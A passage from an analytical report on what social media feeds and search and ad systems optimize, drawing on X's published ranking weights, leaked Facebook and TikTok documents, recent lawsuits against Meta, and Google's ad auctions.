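The August code makes about sixty predictions for each post, up from the fifteen in the May notes, and it gives the weights on dwell. The predicted chance that a user will pause on a post has a weight of zero, and the predicted number of seconds has a small positive weight. Based on the weights alone, ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8% chance of a like. JOPR warns against treating this as an exchange rate between seconds and likes, because the model may rescale its predictions. Still, people spend some time on nearly every post they read and like very few of them, so dwell could matter more than its small weight suggests.

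### How to misread a weight

According to an explanation X added to the code on August 14, the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports and likes it has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel out 468 likes, a claim people began to repeat soon after the release because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would have no effect on the score.

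X's figure implies that the average chance of a report is below L/1,000, where L is the average chance of a like. Reports therefore lower the average score by less than 0.234 × L, which is less than half of the 0.5 × L that likes add. Reports matter much more for posts with an unusually high chance of being reported. If the model gave post B in the earlier example a 1 in 2,000 chance of a report from this user, B's score would fall by 0.117 to 0.053 under the August weights, putting it behind A.

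The same caution applies to the link-copying weight, because its effect depends on how often people copy links. Without that frequency, the weights don't support Social Media Today's conclusion that the algorithm is "primarily focused on driving shares". Suppose users like one post in 50 and copy the link of one in 2,000. Likes then add 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the average score, and copied links add the same amount, 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01. X's weights reflect both how much it values an action and how rare the action is. An outsider needs the average probability of each action to separate the two.

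This makes the weights weaker evidence of X's priorities than they seem, but they show what can move a post up or down for a particular user. The negative weights also show that X isn't maximizing every kind of activity.

### After the sum

X adjusts the scores after adding up the predictions. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its own, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The same reduction applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow, according to JOPR. If post B in the example came from an account the user doesn't follow, its August score would fall from 0.17 to about 0.13. It would still rank above post A, if A were an original post from a followed account.

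Two of the adjustments look more like a policy about conversation than an attempt to get clicks. One boosts a post with fewer than 1,000 views from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, moving it toward the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The other raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other. JOPR calls the second change "a bet on conversation". Both fit X's mission, but they would also suit a company that wanted new authors to keep posting and friends to keep coming back.

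The system then sorts the ranked posts into those that are safe for brands and those that aren't, and it can reorder them so that ads appear only beside suitable posts. This is a small example of advertising changing what people see in a feed whose ranking score has no term for revenue.

A separate set of rules determines whether a user can see a post at all. The rules use labels for spam, malicious links, hate, abuse, violent speech and violations of X's civic integrity rules, among others. They are stricter for users who don't follow the post's author. For example, one spam detector is set to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches innocent posts. X removes the posts it flags from non-followers' recommendations, but followers can still see them.

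Any attempt to "protect" the public conversation, as X's mission promises, would show up more in these rules than in the weights. The rules are also the least complete part of the release. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, found that X had replaced several of the severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99, so outsiders can see that X limits abusive posts but not how abusive a post has to be to be limited. X has begun testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach in the past month, which would help with individual cases.

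According to the guide, X also did not publish the trained values inside Phoenix, the prompts for the Grox component, the ad auction, or the code that builds a user's history of actions. Anyone can train a small version of Phoenix on synthetic data from X, but nobody outside the company can use the release to find out why a real user saw a particular post.

### Meta and TikTok in words

Meta has explained its method without publishing its weights. In a 2021 post on Meta's engineering blog, Lada, Wang and Yan described how Facebook's feed scores posts by adding up weighted predictions, as X's does. They wrote that Facebook also used surveys asking people whether a post was worth their time. Without the weights, a reader can't tell which post in the earlier example Facebook would show first.

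The Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier essay identifies Facebook's target as Meaningful Social Interactions, a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The formula measures the number and type of these interactions, although the name suggests a company that wants to bring people together. The essay drew on documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen as well as on what Facebook had published.

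Less was known about TikTok when the essay appeared. Its feed seemed to combine likes, comments and playing time, and TikTok's documentation named watching a video to the end as a strong signal. The essay suggests that this may be why videos under 15 seconds still dominated the app after TikTok lifted its limit on length, since people are more likely to finish a short video. A creator deciding how long to make a video could have used that documentation, but would have got no help from TikTok's mission of inspiring creativity.

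### Three recent systems

Engineers still publish papers about recommenders, mainly for other engineers. They tend to be more candid in these papers than companies are on their mission pages, because no one will adopt a technique unless it improves some metric.

Tubi, a video streaming service, used to train a click model with weights, much as YouTube had in 2016. It then switched to predicting watch time directly, as Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems* explains. The difficulty with watch time is that most impressions produce zero seconds and a few produce hours. Tubi used Tweedie regression, a method designed for data with many zeros and a long tail of large values. For a prediction μ and an actual watch time y, training minimizes

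−y μ^(1−r)/(1 − r) + μ^(2−r)/(2 − r)

where r is a number between 1 and 2 that the engineers choose. The slope of this loss is μ^(−r) × (μ − y), so over many identical impressions the best prediction is exactly the average watch time. For the video with 1,000 impressions and 10,000 seconds of viewing, it would give 10, without the small error in YouTube's odds.

In tests on users, Tubi's revenue rose by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, while a simpler conversion metric fell slightly. Shaped presents this as better alignment with the company's main business goals. Revenue and watch time took precedence when the launch metrics moved in different directions, which is better evidence of Tubi's priorities than a list of everything it measures would be.

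Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described a more radical design in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A single model generates recommendations directly, whereas older systems select and rank them in separate stages. Kuaishou first trains the model to predict videos from users' past behavior, then trains it further to raise a reward. Part of that reward is a score from another model, which combines predictions of actions such as watching and liking. Kuaishou reported that time spent rose by 0.54% in its main app and 1.24% in its lighter version, and that a measure of how often users return over seven days also rose.

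In a system like Kuaishou's, the ranking score and the training objective begin to merge. An outsider can look up the weight X puts on a reply in a file, but at Kuaishou part of that judgment is inside a trained model, so publishing the code would not reveal it.

In January 2026, Meta's engineers described a system that comes closer to measuring what users want. They asked people watching Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well a video matched their interests, and trained a model to predict the answers. Its predictions became one of the inputs to the ranking. The launch metrics included survey ratings as well as engagement, and Meta reported that both improved. This is evidence that Meta optimizes for something besides clicks and time spent, but it doesn't show what Meta would have done if ratings had gone up and engagement had gone down.

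### What published sources can leave out

Companies decide which systems to write about and when. Their papers usually describe changes that worked, and they have little reason to publish a test in which users were happier but watched less. So the published record probably makes mission and revenue look more compatible than they are, even if every number in it is correct.

Code also matters less than training data. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that two recommenders trained on the same data with different algorithms will behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. The patterns a feed exploits are in the records of what users did, which companies can't release without violating people's privacy. The essay considers a feed's configuration, such as its inputs and its definition of engagement, essential to transparency, and notes that a company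 could publish it without any code.

Readers of the same code can disagree about what rules it contains. Antipov reports that X's feed discards posts more than 48 hours old. JOPR found separate age limits for different sources of posts and considers a single 48-hour cutoff too broad a description. The code also contains features that X has switched off, including a different way of computing scores, which X could turn on without writing new code.

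The published version may also differ from the one that is running. Twitter stored its 2023 formula apart from the code because it changed the weights so often, and Social Media Today later reported that the company had not kept Musk's pledge to keep the code up to date. The August 2026 weights are a copy made on August 12. Some settings for promoting small authors vary between experimental groups, so two users may see different feeds on the same day, both consistent with the code.

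Musk acknowledged the problem in July 2026. He promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers would need access to X's servers, because the public files alone don't show what code the live system runs.

Outsiders would also need X's experiment records to learn why it chose each weight. X has documented one change from beginning to end, the extra weight on replies between people who follow each other. For most of the other weights, outsiders can see the value X kept, but not the values it tried and rejected or the launch metric it used to choose between them.

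## Internal documents about Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok

Outsiders have seen some of Facebook's experiment records, though they lack most of X's. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US regulators, Congress and journalists thousands of pages of internal research she had copied, which the journalists called the Facebook Papers. Lawsuits have since revealed emails and presentations from Meta, YouTube and TikTok. Such documents can show the targets executives gave their teams and the changes managers turned down, which published code can't.

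### A new mission, then a new ranking

Facebook changed its mission and its ranking within seven months, so it comes closest to a test of whether one follows from the other. On June 22, 2017, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replaced the old aim of making the world "more open and connected" with the mission of building community and bringing the world closer together. On January 11, 2018, he wrote that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI.

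In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), which drew on Haugen's documents, Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the first weights Facebook gave to interactions. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, so an exchange between friends counted for more than one between strangers.

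Suppose Facebook expects a holiday photo to draw 40 likes and one long comment, and a post about immigration to draw 10 likes and six long comments. Before the adjustment, when a like counted for 1 point and a long comment for 30, the photo would have scored 70 and the immigration post 190, whether or not the six commenters enjoyed the conversation.

Anyone who took the new mission seriously in 2017 would have expected Facebook to start favoring contact between people over passive viewing, and the weights did favor it. The mission predicted the direction of the change better than research on corporate values would suggest.

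But the mission and the ranking may have had a common cause. Hagey and Horwitz found in the documents that likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been posting less of their own material since at least 2015. Staff worried that users might eventually leave. A ranking that rewarded comments and reshares was an obvious response, and an outsider who had seen the usage figures could have predicted it without knowing the mission.

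Zuckerberg warned in January 2018 that a change to Facebook would probably lead people to spend less time on the site. Three weeks later he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. After Haugen testified to Congress in 2021, Zuckerberg cited the change as something a company that put profit above people would not have done.

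The drop in hours was a real loss for Facebook, and companies rarely volunteer a figure like that. But it doesn't establish the motive, because a company that fears its users will stop posting may value an hour of passive video less than an exchange between friends. The drop Zuckerberg reported also came in the last quarter of 2017, before he announced the new goal, so it is better evidence of how Facebook treated viral video than of why it gave a comment 30 points.

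### The fixes Facebook adopted and refused

Facebook's researchers soon concluded that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties in Europe complained to the company that the ranking pushed them toward attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

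One cause was the weight Facebook gave the angry-face emoji. Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that, starting in 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

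That fix turned out to have no downside, but another involved a tradeoff. Part of the score rewarded posts that Facebook expected people to keep resharing down the chain. Facebook removed this part for health and civic posts in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false material. Staff then proposed removing it more widely. According to an employee's notes of the discussion, found by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was reluctant to apply the change broadly, and Facebook wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

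The trade-off test calls for this kind of record. By 2020, MSI was both a goal for the ranking and a launch metric for changes to it. Researchers had shown that points for comments and reshares were a poor proxy for meaningful contact in at least some kinds of posts, and the company still gave the points priority when the two conflicted. The evidence is limited to one employee's summary of a decision about one proposal. In August 2021, Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to catch them.

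Haugen chose what to copy and was looking for problems, so she would have been less likely to copy tests in which the new ranking made people happier.

### Time-spent goals at Meta

Zuckerberg's announcement in 2018 suggested that Facebook cared less than it used to about how much time people spent on it. Lawyers have disputed in two courts whether Meta's executives stopped setting goals for time spent.

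In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 29 state attorneys general accused Meta of designing harmful features and misleading the public about them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed their evidence in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on June 29, 2026. She cited an internal document in which Meta listed raising time spent by 12% among its goals and called US teenagers "key". She did not give the document's date.

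Reuters reported in February 2026 that Mark Lanier, the lawyer for a young woman suing Meta in Los Angeles, showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. Lanier contrasted these with Zuckerberg's 2024 statement to Congress that Meta didn't give its teams the goal of maximizing time. Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have goals for time spent but had since changed its approach, so the dates of the documents matter. Reuters also described a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, under which daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026.

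Neither a milestone nor a term in a ranking score is necessarily a team target. Zuckerberg's testimony could be accurate if executives only watched the figure and no team was required to raise it. But a company that sets milestones for a 15% rise over three years wants that rise, and its staff would presumably notice which launches helped.

According to the federal record, Meta also considered showing teenagers fewer ads on Reels, Instagram's short videos, to increase their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth". The states say Meta wanted to keep these users into adulthood, when they typically bring in more ad revenue. On that reading, Meta would have given up some income now to earn more later, though an outsider who noticed the reduction in ads might have taken it for restraint. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, testified that substantially all of the company's 2024 revenue came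 from advertising.

Some of the evidence supports Meta. In a 2023 presentation, Instagram reported that 56% of the teenagers it had surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media, and that those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Zuckerberg made a similar point to the Los Angeles jury when he asked, if people weren't having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

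Meta therefore has a commercial reason to prevent the worst overuse. But the model by Kleinberg and colleagues describes the same situation, and in it sessions are longest just before the point at which people quit. A company that is concerned only about deletions has no reason to stop lengthening sessions much before that point.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube's goal for viewing time is public because its executives were proud of it. In 2012, they set a target of a billion hours of video watched per day by the end of 2016, about ten times the amount at the time. YouTube reached the target in October 2016. The investor John Doerr devoted a chapter to it in *Measure What Matters* (2018), his book about goal-setting.

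Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who later wrote about satisfaction surveys, had argued for this in a 2011 email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". In Doerr's book, he compares two videos for someone who wants to tie a bow tie. The first teaches it clearly in a minute, while the second is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and may not teach the viewer to tie one. Colleagues from Google's search engine would rank the first video higher, but Goodrow preferred the second.

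He believed that people who keep watching are enjoying themselves, so watch time measures their happiness. The argument is sincere, but it makes the mistake that Kleinberg and colleagues warn about with their earphone example. In 2016, the last year of the push for a billion hours, Covington and colleagues published a training objective that counted seconds of watch time, and his view helps explain why.

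Goodrow also reports a case in which YouTube put viewers ahead of watch time. While pursuing its billion-hour goal, YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos with shocking thumbnails. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a percent. YouTube kept the change because it thought viewers were better off, and within three months watch time in the test had more than recovered. It counts in YouTube's favor that it accepted the loss before knowing it was temporary. However, this is an executive's own account of a success, and the loss was small.

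The goal lapsed once YouTube reached it. Bloomberg reported that by April 2019 YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time", meant to favor more constructive viewing. Plaintiffs don't accept that the incentives changed. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief for school districts, starts with YouTube's business model when arguing that the company was careless, and does the same for Meta, TikTok and Snap. The brief is one side's argument, and a business model is evidence about a company's goal rather than about the weights in its ranking.

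### TikTok's formula and its screen-time tool

TikTok hasn't published a ranking formula, but someone leaked one. Ben Smith described it in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, a New York Times article of December 2021. TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written an explanation of the recommender for colleagues without technical training, and it included a simplified equation:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

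As in X's score, each P is a predicted probability and each V is a weight. E(playtime) is the predicted time a user will spend watching. The document didn't give the weights, so readers can't tell from it whether a like counts for more than ten seconds of viewing.

The TikTok document was more explicit about purpose. The engineers wrote that TikTok's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and that it pursued this through retention (whether people come back) and time spent. Few documents lay out a company's goal, metrics and ranking formula together. Creativity and joy, the two words in TikTok's mission, matter only if they make people watch longer or return.

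A second set of documents became public by accident. Kentucky was one of more than a dozen states that sued TikTok in October 2024, and its lawyers blacked out the confidential parts of the complaint so poorly that reporters could copy and paste the hidden text. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published what they found.

The most useful passages concern a tool that reminds teenagers when they have used TikTok for an hour. In TikTok's tests, it reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One of its measures of success was whether it improved public trust through media coverage. A project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent", though users and parents would naturally have assumed that it was.

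The complaint also alleges that TikTok changed its ranking after finding that the main feed showed too many people it considered unattractive. If so, the ranking included a judgment about attractiveness that nobody could have guessed from the mission statement or the leaked equation.

Other claims in the complaint depend on the state's arithmetic. TikTok's researchers had estimated that it takes 260 videos to form a habit, and Kentucky's lawyers calculated that a user could watch that many in less than 35 minutes. Their calculation assumes that each video lasts eight seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take more than two hours. TikTok responded that the complaint used misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context. Kentucky's lawyers chose the passages, and readers of the complaint can't see the surrounding text.

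### Meta's denials and its employees' messages

Gonzalez Rogers quoted both public and private statements in her June 2026 order, which allows a closer comparison between them. Meta had asked her for summary judgment, which would have ended the states' claims without a trial. The states argued that Meta had denied making its products addictive while its staff believed the opposite. The table matches each denial with evidence on the same subject.

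| Public statement | Internal evidence |
|---|---|
| Meta to the BBC, 2018: "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process | An employee: "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology to promote product engagement" |
| Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, to Congress, 2021: "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive" | A 2019 company presentation on teenagers' well-being: "addiction is common on IG" |
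| Antigone Davis, head of safety, to Congress, 2021: "I disagree with calling our products addictive" | An email from Davis on "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction" |
| Davis, asked by a senator whether Meta's business model was to hold people's attention for longer: "that is not actually how we build our products" | The company goal of raising time spent by 12% |

Davis's last answer matters most here because it is a claim about what Meta optimizes. It is more specific than any mission statement, and evidence could disprove it. Whether it was false in 2021 depends partly on when the 12% goal applied. If the goal dates from 2015, Meta could have changed by the time Davis answered.

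The other rows are weaker evidence than they seem. An employee can believe that a product exploits people's weaknesses even if no one designed it to, so the statement to the BBC could still be true. Mosseri spoke of what "the research" suggested, and a single company presentation is only part of the research.

Meta's lawyers argued more broadly that the denials couldn't be false because social media addiction isn't an accepted diagnosis. Neither of the two standard manuals of disorders lists it. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Meta had denied addiction in general terms, without mentioning a diagnosis. A jury could reasonably understand the denials to mean that Meta didn't design its apps in ways that lead teenagers to use them compulsively and to their own harm. The jury could then decide whether that was true.

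The lawyers also argued that the speakers might not have known what some employees believed. But the states had a 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, about problematic use, and Zuckerberg's deposition, in which he agreed that Meta knew such use was a real issue for "a meaningful portion" of its users. Another employee wrote that Instagram "is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" at the mention of dopamine. The judge found this evidence enough to let a jury decide what each speaker knew.

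Meta also had tools to limit time, called Daily Limit and Take a Break. The states called them a public relations stunt, citing an internal document in which an employee wrote that such tools "served as proof points" but didn't do much to change behavior. Kentucky made almost the same allegation about TikTok. If both allegations are right, a feature that appears to serve users' well-being is poor evidence of what a company optimizes unless the company also reports how much the feature changed users' behavior.

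### Whether 62 statements were puffery

Meta argued that 62 of the statements were puffery or mere aspiration, too vague to support a claim of deception. A mission statement is an obvious candidate for this defense, because nobody can measure whether Meta is building "the future of human connection" or prove in court that it isn't.

Gonzalez Rogers had considered this argument earlier, when Meta moved to dismiss the suit. She said then that some of the statements might be vague enough to count as puffery and that others could deceive people in context. She also declined to assess them one at a time, because the states alleged that they formed a single scheme to hide the platforms' risks. In June 2026 she found that Meta had offered no reason to change that analysis.

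The states had put forward more than a hundred statements, but neither side had given the judge a list of those at issue, and Meta's lawyers couldn't identify them when she asked at a hearing in April. She wouldn't rule on statements she hadn't seen, and she didn't have to, because a single misrepresentation that a jury could find deceptive was enough for the deception claims to proceed.

So the judge never ruled that any of the 62 was a statement of fact. Meta lost the motion but could still make the argument at trial. The trial never resolved it, because Meta and the states settled in August, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

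Meta's lawyers also argued that many of its statements, including those on its website, weren't aimed at persuading consumers to use its apps, and that the First Amendment protected some statements as opinion. One statement they called opinion was Zuckerberg's remark to Congress that Meta's platforms "help people stay connected to people they care about", which is nearly a paraphrase of the company's mission. The judge thought it equally plausible that such remarks were meant to reassure customers and improve the brand, and left the question to a jury.

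The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California thus allowed that mission-like language could matter in court as part of a larger pattern. A company that says only that it connects people is probably safe, which gives lawyers a reason to keep missions vague. A company that also denies, in checkable terms, that it builds its products to hold attention takes a greater risk, and the vaguer statement may then help show what impression it wanted to give.

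### What the states had not proved

A judge who denies summary judgment has decided only that a jury could find for the side opposing the motion, not that the accusations are true. She has to read the evidence in the way most favorable to that side. Gonzalez Rogers wrote repeatedly that the facts were in dispute, including whether social media addiction exists and whether Meta designed its platforms to cause it.

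The employees' messages are better evidence of what Meta knew about its effects than of what its systems optimized. One employee described the whole News Feed system as "aimed at engagement", which is about as close as the messages come to describing a training objective. That description is consistent with the MSI weights, but it doesn't show what any model was trained to predict or how much weight a prediction got. People also exaggerate in chat messages, and the employees who worry most may write the most.

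The case wasn't mainly about ranking, either, so even a complete victory for the states would not have been a ruling on how Meta orders a feed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what their users post, and Gonzalez Rogers had limited the states' claims because of it. The states could base their claims only on filters that alter people's appearance, features for restricting time, and Instagram's option to hold several accounts.

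### The Los Angeles verdict

The suit in which Lanier questioned Zuckerberg reached a verdict on March 25, 2026. The plaintiff, known in court as Kaley or KGM, was 20 and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by challenging the apps' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the total to Meta and the rest to YouTube's owner, Google. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

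Jurors saw internal Meta documents about recruiting young users. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Such documents are evidence that Meta wanted to grow by attracting young users, but a company could pursue that goal with many different ranking scores.

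The jury found both companies negligent and their negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It didn't have to decide that they had created her mental health problems. Michigan Public reports that the defense pointed to emotional and physical abuse at home and to the fact that her therapist never noted social media as a factor. The jury also didn't have to work out what the recommendation models optimize, since a company could lose a case like this because of autoplay and beauty filters even if its ranking were ideal.

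The verdict isn't final. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn it or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Google said that YouTube would appeal too, and by July 16 both companies were contesting the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending, but the second Los Angeles test case won't produce a verdict on Meta because the company settled during jury selection in late October, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

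### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico sued Meta separately from the 29 states and won two cases in 2026. In the first, which concerned young users, a jury found on March 24 that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms, and counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, the total was $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

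Those 75,000 violations are an estimate of how many young people the missing information affected. Under the jury instruction quoted in New Mexico Courts' *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court* (2026), jurors were to count people under 18 in the state who had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the alleged risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. The count doesn't show how many of Meta's claims were false or which ones caused the harm.

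Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. He also found that the platforms had facilitated child sexual exploitation. He ordered the $567 million fund, warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18.

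Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta may therefore keep its ranking as it is, and the order limits only how long a teenager can be exposed to it. The measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta said it would appeal both the jury's award and the judge's ruling.

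The second case was about privacy and content moderation. It arose because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, and on October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $580 per violation.

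Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the suit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech", and the company told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). If the judgment survives, it will be by far the most expensive of the three outcomes. It concerns what Meta told people about their data and its moderation, and includes no finding on how Meta ranked their feeds. New Mexico's lawyers won by comparing specific statements with specific practices, which they could not have done with a promise as general as bringing the world closer together.

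## Evidence on search, shopping and advertising systems

In 1998, when Google was still a prototype at Stanford, its founders made a claim about advertising that was specific enough to check. Sergey Brin and Larry Page presented the prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, and wrote in an appendix, "Advertising and Mixed Motives", that the goals of an ad-funded business "do not always correspond to providing quality search to users".

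Brin and Page expected ad-funded search engines to favor advertisers over users, in ways that even experts would struggle to detect. One of the top results for "cellular phone" on their Google prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on its own name, which it wouldn't have needed on a better search engine.

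Google began selling search ads two years later. Battelle (2007) reprinted the appendix in *For What It's Worth*, partly because the number of ads in Google's results was gradually increasing. Much of the evidence since then comes from lawsuits, where a judge's finding after a trial is stronger evidence than a regulator's allegation or a company's defense.

### How Google ranks results and ads

Google's organic (non-ad) results come from a different system than its ads. To evaluate the organic ranking, Google pays thousands of outside raters to judge how good a page is and how well it meets the need behind a search. Its engineers combine the ratings into an information satisfaction (IS) score and check whether a proposed change raises it. They also run A/B tests on users.

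Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified at the company's 2023 antitrust trial that Google also uses thirteen months of users' clicks to help rank pages, through a system called Navboost. Google tells the public that raters' scores don't directly affect where a site appears, but court records show that it has also trained some of its ranking models on those scores. Both can be true, because a rating can influence a model without changing the position of the site that received it.

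Google says it does not accept payment to rank pages higher in its organic results. If that is true, its mission predicts fairly well what the organic system optimizes. A company that wanted to make information "universally accessible and useful" might well pay people to judge whether results are useful, and adopt changes that raise the scores they give.

Google sells ad positions by auction, each time someone makes a search that advertisers want. In simplified form, it ranks the ads by

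score = bid × predicted click rate × quality

The bid is the most an advertiser will pay for a click. A model predicts the click rate, and the quality factor reflects qualities such as the ad's relevance and how good the page it links to is. Google's real formula has more inputs, including minimum scores and the context of the search.

Google runs two ranking systems with different objectives and shows their output on the same page. Its mission to organize the world's information applies to both, but nobody would expect from reading it that one of them uses advertisers' bids.

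### An auction with two advertisers

Suppose two shops compete for one ad position on searches for running shoes, and both have a quality factor of 1.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 2% | 0.08 |
| B | $2 | 5% | 0.10 |

B wins with half of A's bid. In this kind of auction, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score, so B pays 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = $1.60 per click. If Google shows the ad 1,000 times, it gets 50 clicks and $80. If Google ranked ads by bid alone, A would win and pay B's bid of $2, and Google would get 20 clicks and $40.

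Including predicted clicks in the score therefore doubles Google's income here, and users see the ad that more of them want to click. Google's and users' interests diverge when page quality differs. If B's page is slow and misleading and Google gives it a quality factor of 0.7, B's score falls to 0.07. A wins and pays 0.07 ÷ 0.02 = $3.50 per click, which brings in $70 per thousand showings. Google has given up $10 per thousand showings to send people to a better page. It might do that because it cares about users or because it expects people who land on bad pages to stop clicking on ads, and the formula would be the same in either case.

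### How Google raised its ad prices

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in United States v. Google that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. It did this through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US Department of Justice's court slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote his finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level".

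Google sells these ads by auction, so it raised prices by changing how the auction worked. Plaintiffs called the adjustable parts of the auction "pricing knobs". One of them, squashing, could raise the runner-up's score so that the winner paid more. In 2014, Google also stopped letting advertisers limit their bids to exact keywords. A shop that had bid only on "running shoes" could then be entered in auctions for related searches, so each auction had more bidders.

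The same two shops show what such changes do. B wins in every row of this table, and quality factors are all 1.

| What happens | Runner-up's score | B pays per click | Google earns per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auction | 0.08 | $1.60 | $80 |
| A raises its bid to $4.80 | 0.096 | $1.92 | $96 |
| Google counts A's click rate as 2.4% | 0.096 | $1.92 | $96 |
| Broader matching adds a third shop that bids $3 and has a 3% click rate | 0.09 | $1.80 | $90 |

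An advertiser can't tell from its bill whether a competitor bid more or Google changed the rules. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta recalled findings that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the ordinary "noise" of an auction, and that it rarely announced the changes.

This judge's finding is the best evidence of what any company in this field optimizes in its ad system, because the judge heard both sides before ruling. It is better evidence about launches than about any model's training objective.

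It is also weaker evidence about the mission than it may seem, because a company can overcharge advertisers and still organize the world's information very well. Advertisers paid too much, but users in the example see B's ad whichever way Google sets the price.

### Whether worse results cost a search engine money

In 2024, Mehta also found that Google had studied in 2020 whether it would lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse, and had concluded that it wouldn't. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with real competitors would expect to lose customers.

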